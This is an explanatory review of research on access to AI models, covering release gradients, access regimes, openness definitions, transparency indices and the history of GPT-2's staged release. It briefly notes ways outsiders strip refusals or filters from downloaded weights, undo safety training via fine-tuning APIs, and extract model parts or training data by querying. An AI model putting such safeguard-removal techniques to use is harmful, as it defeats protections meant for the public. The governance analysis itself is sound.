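# Research on Access to AI Models: Release, Staged Release and Structured Access

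## What is access to an AI model, and which research deals with it?

Model access means the ways people and organisations can use, examine or change an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A company that has trained a model can keep it in-house, let the public ask it questions on a website, let other firms build software on it, or post it online for anyone to copy. It can also do several of these at once for different people. Research on model access covers what each arrangement makes possible, who benefits and what harm may follow. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, trace current interest in this young subject to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019.

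### What a trained model consists of

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, programs made up of many layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that expresses its strength. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments initiated at a summit in 2023, describes how the weights get their values. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which fits it to a task or teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Building a leading system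 from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Because the weights store the result of this training, anyone with a copy of them can avoid most of that cost.

To run a model's weights, a computer needs inference code, the program that turns a user's input into an output. A developer needs training code to produce new weights. Meta, for instance, publishes inference code with its Llama models but no training code. Other components include the training data and documentation such as a model card, which sets out the model's purpose, test results and safety features.

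In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorts these parts by what outsiders can do with them. Access to the model itself lets people use and study it. The training data, the record of how the developer chose it and the results of earlier tests help outsiders judge the model's risks. Training code, configuration settings and a technical paper help them build a similar model. Solaiman acknowledges that the sorting is rough, because nobody can replicate a model exactly without its full training data. Developers may withhold data because of privacy and consent, while competition and fear of misuse matter more for training code.

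A model also differs from the system through which most people use it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. The distinction matters for safety because both the model and the system around it can include protections. A person who runs the weights without the system can leave out its filter for dangerous questions. If the model itself has learned to refuse such questions, removing that behavior takes some further training or tampering. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish deployment, which puts a complete system into use, from release, which makes the underlying model available to others as a download or through a controlled connection.

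### Querying, fine-tuning, inspecting and downloading

Querying a model means sending it an input and receiving its output. Members of the public do this by typing into a chat window, while programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. An API makes it practical to send a model many thousands of questions automatically and compare the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and compute a probability for each candidate before choosing the next one. Some APIs also return these probabilities, so researchers can see how close the model came to giving another answer.

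Fine-tuning through an API gives users more access. The user uploads training examples, the provider runs the extra training, and the user can then query the altered model without holding its weights. Inspecting a model means looking at its weights or its activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for a particular input. Bucknall and Trager list modification as a separate ability because some researchers need to change these internal values and see how this affects the output. Interpretability research, which tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, often requires both inspection and modification.

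Anyone who downloads the weights can do all of this without asking permission, if they have the hardware. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this requires 11 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Storing each weight in one byte halves the memory and reduces the requirement to eight chips, which cost about 200,000 dollars before servers and electricity. Full fine-tuning needs about 3.25 terabytes of memory. A small model with 8 billion weights, by contrast, can run on a personal computer.

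Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access. In their usage, a developer releases a component by making it available, and people have access to it only if they also have the money, skills and tools to use it. A university group that could easily afford a paid API may be unable to run a model that is free to download but needs a rack of chips. Most other researchers use "access" for what the developer permits, whether or not the user has the means to make use of it.

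### Aspects, styles, groups and regimes

The vocabulary for those permissions comes largely from *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024), which divides access into three elements. A *model aspect* is a component of a model, or broader information about it, that a developer can share, such as weights, code, training data or outputs. An *access style* is the way the developer provides an aspect, including any permissions and restrictions. Examples are querying, inspecting, fine-tuning and downloading. An *access group* is a class of users with its own needs, goals, abilities and permissions. These groups include the developer's staff, government bodies, trusted auditors and business partners, the research community, and the general public.

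In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) define an *access regime* as the full set of access styles that a developer grants to all its users for one model. In their example, an AI safety institute (a government body that tests models) receives the weights, trusted researchers get fine-tuning through an API, and the public gets a chat interface.

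In this example, the institute's staff can run the model on their own machines, examine its internal values, and retrain it to remove its refusals and see what it does without them. The researchers can alter the model's behaviour with their own examples, but only by methods that the API offers, and the company can see what they upload. Chat users see only the model's outputs, after any filtering. Although everyone is using the same underlying weights, the institute may well find a dangerous ability that no chat user would come across. A safety test done in the chat window is therefore rather weak evidence of what the institute's copy could do if someone misused it. The company can quickly close a researcher's account or tighten the chat filters, but it has no control over the institute's computers and has to trust the institute to guard its copy.

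Kembery and Reed suggest that companies lay out such choices in a grid, with columns for four access styles (chat interface, querying API, fine-tuning API and downloadable weights) and rows for four user groups, from governments to the public. Each of the sixteen cells records whether the evidence supports giving that group that style of access, weighs against it, or is not yet conclusive. They filled in their sample grid with hypothetical values, but the format still shows how much is lost by asking only whether a model is open or closed, since that question reduces sixteen decisions to one.

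The boundaries between the grid's cells are not firm, because access to one aspect of a model can reveal another. Solaiman mentions that a testing tool built by EleutherAI, a research collective, was used to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the company's API alone. Security researchers have since extracted parts of commercial models by querying them. A developer that believes it is sharing only outputs may therefore be sharing more. Kembery and colleagues regard the existing lists of access styles as provisional.

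### What is at stake in loose and tight access

If access is too loose, misuse can become impossible to stop completely. After the public can download a model's weights, hosting sites may delete their copies. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stops many casual wrongdoers, but determined people can keep a copy or post it elsewhere. Kembery and colleagues point out that one bad decision in one country then exposes every other country for as long as the files exist. The developer also can no longer see who uses the model and for what, and an open release can leave governments knowing less about how people use AI. Even when people can't download the weights, extra information about a model, such as a record of its internal reasoning, may help attackers get round its safeguards.

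Restricting access too tightly also does harm, partly by concentrating power. Only a few wealthy companies have the data, computers and staff to build leading models. Solaiman argues that if they alone can study and adapt these models, they also decide how the models behave for people across the world who had no say. Kembery and colleagues give the example of languages with little written material online. Speakers of such a language may depend on outsiders to fine-tune a model for them, and a company that withholds fine-tuning shuts them out, perhaps without meaningfully reducing risk.

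Tight access can also hold up safety research. Bucknall and Trager found direct evidence of this in interviews with AI researchers and a review of published papers. Scientists had dropped some lines of work because they could not get adequate access to suitable models. Most other arguments for and against wider access rest on reasoning about what could happen, with few measurements to support them.

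A developer in doubt has good reason to withhold downloadable weights at first, because they can be released later but not recalled. The 
case for starting with tight restrictions is weaker for the access regime as a whole, because delay can hold back safety research. Kembery and colleagues suggest that the present, while models are perhaps still low in risk, may be a critical period for this research, and work left undone now would be missing when more dangerous models arrive. Developers can also take partial measures, such as giving an institute or a vetted laboratory deep access without publishing anything.

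Researchers broadly agree that how open access should be depends on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues allow that, for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on the decision-maker's tolerance for risk. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that access should narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits downloadable models with decentralising power and enabling safety research, but notes that people can tamper with them after release. Researchers disagree mostly about where to set the limits on access and who should set them.

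### Earlier reviews of the research

Few authors have tried to survey this work as a single field. Solaiman's 2023 review takes up less than a page, before her ranking of release methods from fully closed to fully open. She mentions two attempts to agree on norms, one by the Partnership on AI and one at Stanford University, and notes that no standards body existed to settle the matter. She also cites a survey of language technology researchers, about half of whom believed that developers bear ethical responsibility when others misuse a publicly released system.

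The fullest earlier review is the second appendix to the paper by Kembery and colleagues. It sorts the literature into four strands.

Research on structured access and information security covers how a developer can let outsiders use a model under control, and whether that control holds. It includes studies of what safety researchers and auditors need, and attempts to steal models by querying them. The appendix also cites theoretical work suggesting that leading companies might be unable to protect their weights against sophisticated attackers, including states. This affects every other strand of the research, because even a carefully designed access policy achieves little if someone can steal the weights.

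The open-versus-closed debate borrowed its terms from software, where "open source" has a settled meaning. In 2024, however, open-source AI had no official definition, and writers applied the label to quite different access regimes. Some researchers therefore turned to hybrid arrangements, in which a developer shares some aspects of a model and withholds others. Others tried to estimate marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Formal proposals for a definition have appeared since, but Bengio and colleagues still report disagreement about which components a developer must publish to call a model open source.

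Deployment governance covers the safety frameworks in which companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI set out how they handle severe risks. Kembery and colleagues found no explicit criteria in these frameworks for which group should get which style of access, though Anthropic had named a tiered access system as a priority.

On government practice, the appendix reports that no major legislation explicitly distinguished between access styles. It finds the European Union's AI Act unclear about what information model providers must give outside evaluators, and it describes a US consultation on downloadable weights that drew 332 comments. This part of the appendix has become outdated fastest, since *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) can already match three levels of access for evaluators, from outputs alone to all of a model's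 internals, to the wording of a European code of practice on what access is "appropriate".

The four strands describe the research adequately, with two gaps. Neither the appendix nor the paper's full list of 64 references includes a study devoted to the staged release of GPT-2. This omission is odd because Solaiman, whose paper is on the list, shows that developers mostly released models openly until GPT-2 and restricted them more often afterwards. Bucknall, who co-wrote the 2024 review, had also named GPT-2 a year earlier as the case that drew attention to the subject. The appendix has a good deal on hosted access and downloadable weights but almost nothing on release over time.

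The other gap arises because the authors wrote in 2024, when, as they noted, researchers had concentrated on access for the public and neglected other groups. Later reviews have not entirely caught up. Toh and Jain give a section to the removal of safeguards from downloaded models, which many experiments have now studied, but on release methods they still start from work published in 2022 and 2023. Meanwhile, companies had begun to treat a named list of customers as an access group. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studies the clearest case, Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave twelve launch partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, a model called Claude Mythos Preview that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and said that it would not make the model generally available. Independent researchers who look for such flaws received no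 access, and Anthropic's existing terms excluded firms from China and Russia.

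## How have researchers classified the ways of sharing a model?

Many later classifications refer to the gradient that Solaiman published in 2023. It arranges the ways of releasing a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) in six levels, from letting nobody outside the developer reach any part of the system to letting anyone download all of it. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models on its website and paid for the research.

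### Six levels from closed to open

A *fully closed* system stays inside the developer's organisation, sometimes inside a single team. Outsiders cannot use it and may not know it exists. If the developer announces it, they see only the samples the developer picks. For example, a company might show pictures of animals and human silhouettes, which reveal little about bias in how the system depicts people. Solaiman's examples are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. The developer keeps full control, but only its own staff can look for faults.

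In a *gradual or staged release*, the developer opens the system in steps and uses the time between them to watch for misuse and study possible harm. Users' access depends on the step, and the developer can still hold back the next one. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four sizes over nine months.

*Hosted access* means the model runs on the developer's servers and people reach it through a website or an app. Midjourney, an image generator, takes requests through the chat service Discord. Users can enter a prompt and see the result, but can do little else. The developer can filter requests, limit their number, close accounts or withdraw the model. Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation.

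With *API access*, users can send requests from their own software, and some providers also let them fine-tune the model. OpenAI's first API for GPT-3 only let users query it. The provider keeps all the controls of a hosted model and can track what each customer does over time. Developers sometimes move from one level to the next, as OpenAI did when it released a hosted version of its image generator DALL·E 2 and added an API seven months later.

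At the *downloadable* level, users have the model's weights and can run, study and alter the model on their own machines. The developer withholds other components, such as the training data. Solaiman's example is OPT-175B, a language model from Meta. The developer can choose who receives the files and can attach a licence, but has no other control over what users do with them.

Anyone can download all the components of a *fully open* system. EleutherAI released its language models GPT-Neo and GPT-J this way, together with the Pile, a large collection of training text. BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, did the same with BLOOM, a multilingual model. BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, but the licensor has to find violations and pursue them in court, which is slow and expensive.

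### Components, gating and timing

The gradient mainly measures how people can access the model itself. Solaiman's other two groups are components that help outsiders judge a system's risks and components that help them build a similar model. These hardly affect a system's place on the gradient until the last level, where the developer has to release everything. Developers often share some of them at much earlier levels, so a hosted model can come with better documentation than a downloadable one. Google published a model card for its language model PaLM and OpenAI published one for GPT-3, although the public could download neither model.

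Gating means admitting only people whom the developer has selected, usually to prevent high-risk uses or uses outside the system's purpose. Solaiman treats it as a separate choice because a developer can gate a website, an API or a download. Only a fully open system cannot be gated, by definition. Gating works better for hosted models than for downloads. A developer that finds out a customer has shared the password to a hosted model can close the account. But if an approved researcher downloads the weights and sends them to a colleague, the developer may never know and can't undo it. Solaiman therefore calls gating unreliable for downloadable models, though she sees some value in making copies harder to obtain.

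Staged release also fits awkwardly on the list, because it describes a schedule, and a system passes through other levels as the schedule advances. Solaiman classifies systems by how developers first released them, so GPT-2 appears on the gradient as a staged release even though anyone can download it today. The six levels therefore combine what a developer shares, when it shares it and, if access is gated, with whom. Kembery and colleagues later separated access styles from access groups, which is more exact, but a grid of styles and groups is harder to take in at a glance than a line.

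### Releases from 2018 to 2022, and since

Solaiman placed prominent systems announced between 2018 and 2022 on the gradient to show how release practices had changed. She drew on existing projects that track and evaluate models, and counted only base models, not fine-tuned or updated versions. She does not claim the list is complete. It also omits systems that companies never announced, so it probably understates how many stayed fully closed.

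For language models, she compared the release method with the date and the number of parameters (weights). Models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open. Larger models tended to be closed, especially those from large companies. OPT-175B and BLOOM were big exceptions, with 175 billion and 176 billion parameters. After GPT-2, developers also moved away from open release for systems that produce images and other kinds of output. The number of new systems rose sharply after 2021, as did the number kept closed. Google and DeepMind accounted for most of the closed systems, while OpenAI most often chose a level between open and closed. The most open systems came from smaller organisations founded with openness as their aim.

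Solaiman gives two possible reasons for the pattern. More powerful models may need more thought and better safeguards before release, but many large companies had also become able to build such models and keep them private. Her data cannot separate caution from commercial interest, because the organisations that could afford a very large model were mostly companies with products to protect. BLOOM is the most informative exception. It was among the largest models of its time, but its makers had no product to protect and released everything. This is only one case, but it suggests that a developer's aims mattered at least as much as the size of its model.

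The six-billion-parameter line no longer holds. When Solaiman and colleagues picked the top-scoring models on a Stanford University leaderboard in early 2025, the two open-weight ones were Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, and DeepSeek v3, a very large model from a Chinese company. Size still influenced the terms of some releases. Alibaba gave the smaller models in its Qwen2 family permissive licences and larger ones more restrictive terms.

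Large companies' preference for controlled release has lasted better. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) summarises that year's AI Index, an annual Stanford survey, which found that API access was the most common form of release among the models it tracked in 2025. Few developers published their training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a capability ranking from 1 September 2026 in which the first four models were closed and the next four were open, so the public could download some very capable models but none of the top four.

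### Defining openness by component

In software, "open source" broadly means that anyone may read, change and pass on the source code, the text that programmers write. A trained model has no obvious equivalent of source code. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) ask whether the source should be the training data, because the weights result from it, or the weights, because people modify them. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. The paper came out of the Columbia Convening, a workshop that Mozilla and Columbia University held in February 2024 for more than 40 researchers and practitioners.

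Their framework divides the model into four kinds of dataset, seven kinds of code and related material, and four kinds of weights. The weights include intermediate checkpoints, which are copies that the developer saves during training and that help researchers study how a model learns. The framework also covers the infrastructure beneath the model, such as chips and their software, and the product built on top of it, including the user interface and the standing instructions that the developer gives the model. Each component can have its own documentation, licence and safeguards. The framework describes releases without grading them, and the group deliberately set no minimum for calling a model open.

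Basdevant and colleagues also sort earlier work by the type of result it produces. Solaiman's gradient places a model on a scale. Other researchers add up points, as in a project at Radboud University in the Netherlands that marks models as open, partly open or closed on 13 criteria. A third approach classifies a model as either open or not open.

The Model Openness Framework, which a group at the Linux Foundation published in March 2024, grades models by which of 15 components their developers release under suitable open licences. A developer that releases the minimum for using the model reaches Class III, "Open Model". Class II, "Open Tooling", requires more of the components, and Class I, "Open Science", requires all of them. A developer can't earn a grade by publishing files under a licence that restricts their use. The developer also has to supply an inventory file that lists each component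 and its licence.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, chose a yes-or-no test. It began drafting a definition for AI in 2023 and published version 1.0 in 2024. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, quotes the definition's four freedoms: people must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose and share it with or without changes. Foster notes that many AI firms meet only some of these conditions but still advertise their models as open, a practice critics call "open washing".

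Few well-known models meet the OSI definition. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the recipe for the training data that the definition requires. Beside this result, Mozilla lists the ten criteria of the OSI's older definition for software, so it is unclear how it judged the rest of each release. However, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) identified 14 releases, including the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, with enough code and data, or information about them, for outsiders to reproduce the training.

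### One model, several verdicts

Llama 3.1 405B can fall into very different categories under these schemes. Meta publishes the weights but not the training code or data, and its own licence lets businesses use the model for free, within limits. In 2023, the OSI said that the licence for the previous generation, Llama 2, was not open source.

| Scheme | What decides the result | Result for Llama 3.1 405B |
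|---|---|---|
| Solaiman's gradient | Which parts outsiders can obtain | Downloadable, one level below fully open |
| Columbia framework | The state of each component | No overall verdict: weights available, training code and data withheld |
| Model Openness Framework | Required components, each under an open licence | Probably no class, because of Meta's licence |
| OSI definition | Freedom to use, study, modify and share | Not open source |

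The conflict is sharper for BLOOM, which is at the most open end of the gradient but has a licence that forbids some uses. Those restrictions are incompatible with the OSI's freedom to use a system for any purpose. BLOOM's makers added them as a safeguard and saw them as part of releasing the model responsibly.

The verdicts are useful to different people. A firm that wants to build a product on Llama needs to know about the licence, which the gradient does not show. A scientist who wants to trace a bias to the training data will get little help from having the weights. A government worried about misuse has less reason to care whether the licence meets the OSI's test, because criminals can ignore the licence. A law that simply exempts "open" models would exempt quite different sets of models depending on which scheme its drafters had in mind.

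### What people need to use a released model

Llama 3.1 also illustrates the distinction between release and access that Solaiman and colleagues draw in *Beyond Release*. They divide access along three axes. *Resourcing* covers the hardware and money people need to run or adapt a model. *Technical usability* covers what makes it easy or hard to work with, such as a chat window, an API, a clear licence, the skill required, and rules on users' age or country. *Utility* is what people can get out of it, which depends on the languages it handles, whether it accepts images, how much text it can take in at once and how recent its training data are.

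On the resourcing axis, running Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per parameter takes eight Nvidia H100 processors. In early 2025 these cost about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 in total, not including the server. The 405 gigabytes of weights would fit on six of these 80-gigabyte processors, but running the model takes extra memory, including up to 123 gigabytes to keep track of the longest text it can handle. Eight is also how many processors a standard server holds. Electricity for a year of continuous use adds about $8,700 at average US prices.

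For most people, paying by the token would be cheaper than buying or renting processors. In early 2025, companies that hosted Llama 3.1 405B charged about $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. A 500-token question with a 100-token answer cost about 0.4 cents, and the price of the eight processors would have paid for about 49 million such exchanges. Renting the processors was also expensive for a small user. At the lowest rate that Solaiman and colleagues found on Hugging Face, $8.25 per processor per hour, eight of them cost about $578,000 a year. If they handled one request at a time, at five seconds each, the same exchange cost about 9 cents. The paper converts this into $18.34 per million input tokens, but its own figures give about $183. Commercial hosts can charge much less because they spread the hardware cost over many customers.

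These prices make the distinction between open and closed models less clear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at the time, which made it cheaper to use than the downloadable Llama. People who used Llama through a hosting company also depended on a provider that could record their requests and cut them off. Unlike Claude's users, they could switch to another provider or buy hardware to run the model themselves, but their day-to-day access was much the same as if they were using a closed model.

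Solaiman and colleagues found few differences between open and closed models on the other two axes. Users could fine-tune all four models in the comparison, and all four had customised licences. Only the two closed models accepted images, but DeepSeek v3, one of the open models, supported the widest range of languages. Four models are a small sample, and the paper gives no way to weigh the variables against each other or combine them into a measure of access. It is better used as a checklist of what a discussion of release may overlook.

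### Do risk and benefit rise evenly with openness?

Solaiman's diagram of the gradient shows that as systems become more open, outside audits and community research become easier, and risks become harder to control. Both of her papers give good reasons to doubt that each step adds about as much risk and benefit as the one before, though the diagram could easily give that impression.

Some steps change much more than others. A developer that moves from a hosted website to an API can still monitor its users and block them. Publishing the weights permanently removes both abilities. The last step, from downloadable to fully open, can matter a great deal to an auditor who wants to examine the training data, but adds little for a criminal who already has a working model. It may matter more to someone who wants to build a harmful model of their own, and Solaiman regards training code and settings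 as high-risk for that reason.

Risk doesn't always increase with openness. A simple chat window lets people with no technical skill use a model, including those who mean harm, while a very large downloadable model is of little use to anyone without a server. *Beyond Release* mentions apps with easy interfaces to image generators, which people have used to make sexual images of others without their consent. Closed models also have weaknesses. Attackers have recovered training data from a language model just by querying it, and fine-tuning through an API can undo a model's safety training, even when the customer doesn't intend it.

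The benefits of openness are just as uneven. Basdevant and colleagues list fifteen, from reproducible research to lower costs for public bodies, and note that openness may be questionable for security but still valuable for competition. A Stanford policy brief from December 2023 tried to improve the gradient by splitting its API and downloadable levels into finer ones. The finer levels describe access better, but the gradient still does not measure risk.

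Solaiman writes that the gradient can't capture every detail of a release, that even fully open systems vary in how well their makers document them, and that no clear standard exists for when a system is safe enough for the public. The order of the levels is still useful because it shows roughly which controls a developer gives up at each step. The danger of a release also depends on what the model can do and who can afford to run it. Her charts don't account for either when comparing different kinds of system, because no common measure of capability existed.

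### What developers disclose

The level of access is also a poor guide to how much a developer tells the public. The main source on this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. Of the 100 yes-or-no indicators in the latest edition, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. A company earns only one point for publishing the weights. It can earn others for stating whether it gives anyone specialised access, how outside researchers can get free API credits and in what stages it released the model.

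*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies. IBM came first with 95 points, and the image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI came last with 14 each. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the others, but they fell into two groups. IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30, which was below the mean for all thirteen companies. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the finished models.

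The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, close to its level of 37 in 2023. Part of this drop comes from changes in method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, says that the team rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. The team also scored some secretive companies for the first time. But other evidence points to a real decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2025 edition is the third, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented its results as current in October 2026.

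Islam and Zaman avoided the problem of changing criteria by applying the same 24 indicators, all about the first and longest phase of training, to 41 releases from 2023 to 2026. They compared successive releases within ten model families and found that disclosure fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Meta named the data sources for the first Llama model and the share of each, but its reports on later versions give only broader descriptions, and Llama 3.1 met 8 of the 24 indicators. The 27 open-weight releases met five on average, while the 14 reproducible ones met 16. Some of that gap results from the method, because Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data both to group the releases and to score them. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and both authors then checked them against the documents.

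Results also depend on what the assessors ask. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public authorities, scored 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the documentation rules in the European Union's AI Act. The average score was 26.9 out of 42. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed to comply with the Act, led with 38. Two small Llama models from Meta also scored above the average, with 31, although Meta had done poorly on the Stanford index. That index covers much that *MÖVE* does not, including how a company monitors its products after release.

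Companies may be disclosing more in private than they tell the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assesses how thirteen organisations document the effects of their models in use. It describes progress as uneven and observes that model providers increasingly share information in private, a trend that voluntary commitments and recent laws reinforce. An index based on public documents doesn't count these disclosures, so a low score can't show how much a regulator or chosen partner has learned.

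## What did staged release achieve, from GPT-2 to later models?

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it said it would not release the full model. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The model could continue almost any opening passage in a matching style and stay coherent for a page or more, though a good sample usually took a few attempts. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects the training text covered heavily, such as Brexit.

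*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information such as passwords). People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI was worried about scale, because a program might produce such text far more cheaply.

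OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, but withheld the larger weights, the training code and the data. It said it was not sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment. It expected others to reproduce the model, and claimed only that withholding these materials would limit who could do so at first and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

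At this point OpenAI had no timetable and had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began using the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second version. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the final release to 5 November.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
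| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of OpenAI's report, a model agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector, an updated report |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older articles still use those figures.)

The fullest account of the process is *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which Irene Solaiman, then at OpenAI, wrote with colleagues and outside partners. Staging by size relies on the smaller versions being similar to the largest one but less capable, so that how people use them can inform the next release decision. Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others would publish a similar model, the demand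 for good uses, and what misuse it had seen or could infer.

### What OpenAI and its partners studied between stages

OpenAI gave selected researchers the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public had them. By August it had four partner institutions. It also published its non-commercial legal agreement so that other laboratories could copy the arrangement.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's writing. In one group of respondents, 72% judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first selected among the model's samples to imitate a disinformation campaign, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI said in its post releasing the 774-million-parameter version that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

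A later Cornell survey asked people to rate the credibility of output from different sizes of the model out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But the August release of the 774-million version had already raised the score by 0.65 points, more than three times the remaining 0.19, so if credibility was the danger, OpenAI had taken the bigger risk before it published these scores.

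Detecting GPT-2's output proved difficult. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that a simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in a text was 88% accurate on unrestricted samples from the smallest version and 74% accurate on those from the largest. Its accuracy was higher, at 93% to 97%, when GPT-2 picked each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, a common setting that makes text more predictable. OpenAI then fine-tuned another language model, RoBERTa, to recognise GPT-2's output, and it detected about 95% of the text from the largest version.

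OpenAI thought that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. Suppose one article in a hundred is synthetic and a detector classifies 95% of both kinds correctly. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 synthetic ones and 495 genuine ones, so about five of every six flagged articles would be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on new material lowered detection accuracy, a problem that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, one of OpenAI's partners, studied.

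The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied misuse of GPT-2 by fine-tuning it on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The fine-tuned models produced propaganda for each position. This shows that an extremist group could do the same, but not that any group wanted to or that the propaganda would have persuaded readers.

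OpenAI also watched public online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing the idea, mostly after the press coverage in February, but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. This kind of monitoring is good at catching amateurs who talk about their plans in public. A state agency with its own programmers would be unlikely to do that, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

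The remaining partner, the University of Oregon, designed tests for bias. OpenAI itself checked for gender, racial and religious bias and published the findings in a model card. It described these checks as incomplete.

### The grounds for the final release

By November, OpenAI had several reasons to publish the full model. It had seen good uses and no strong evidence of misuse. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) lists the good uses as code completion, help with grammar and question-answering systems for medicine. The full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's. OpenAI also wanted to help people build detectors, and it had found that detectors trained on a larger model's output were more accurate and robust.

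Others had released larger language models since August, so withholding the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 could hardly protect anyone. OpenAI still kept to its release schedule because it wanted to give later developers an example of a complete staged release.

### Objections at the time

Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and called the staged release a publicity stunt. The charge spread widely enough that a former OpenAI intern discussed it at length in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before publishing, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. Academics couldn't check the claims because they had no access to the model, and OpenAI had published a list of general risks without a proper risk assessment.

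Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that someone had to create the first ones. His argument supports the experiment even if GPT-2 was fairly harmless, but it doesn't justify showing the model to journalists before researchers. The partnerships later met part of the EFF's complaint, though OpenAI still chose who could study the full model.

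The EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher keeps a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. No company could fix the public's readiness to believe a fake article, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publication. The timing objection became somewhat weaker in May, after OpenAI committed to releasing the model in steps. But it remained unclear what would count as a fix, since OpenAI itself expected detection to stay difficult for a long time.

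Some people outside OpenAI opposed publishing the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been easier to make, and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, set out the case for release and noted that even OpenAI did not claim to be confident about the harm.

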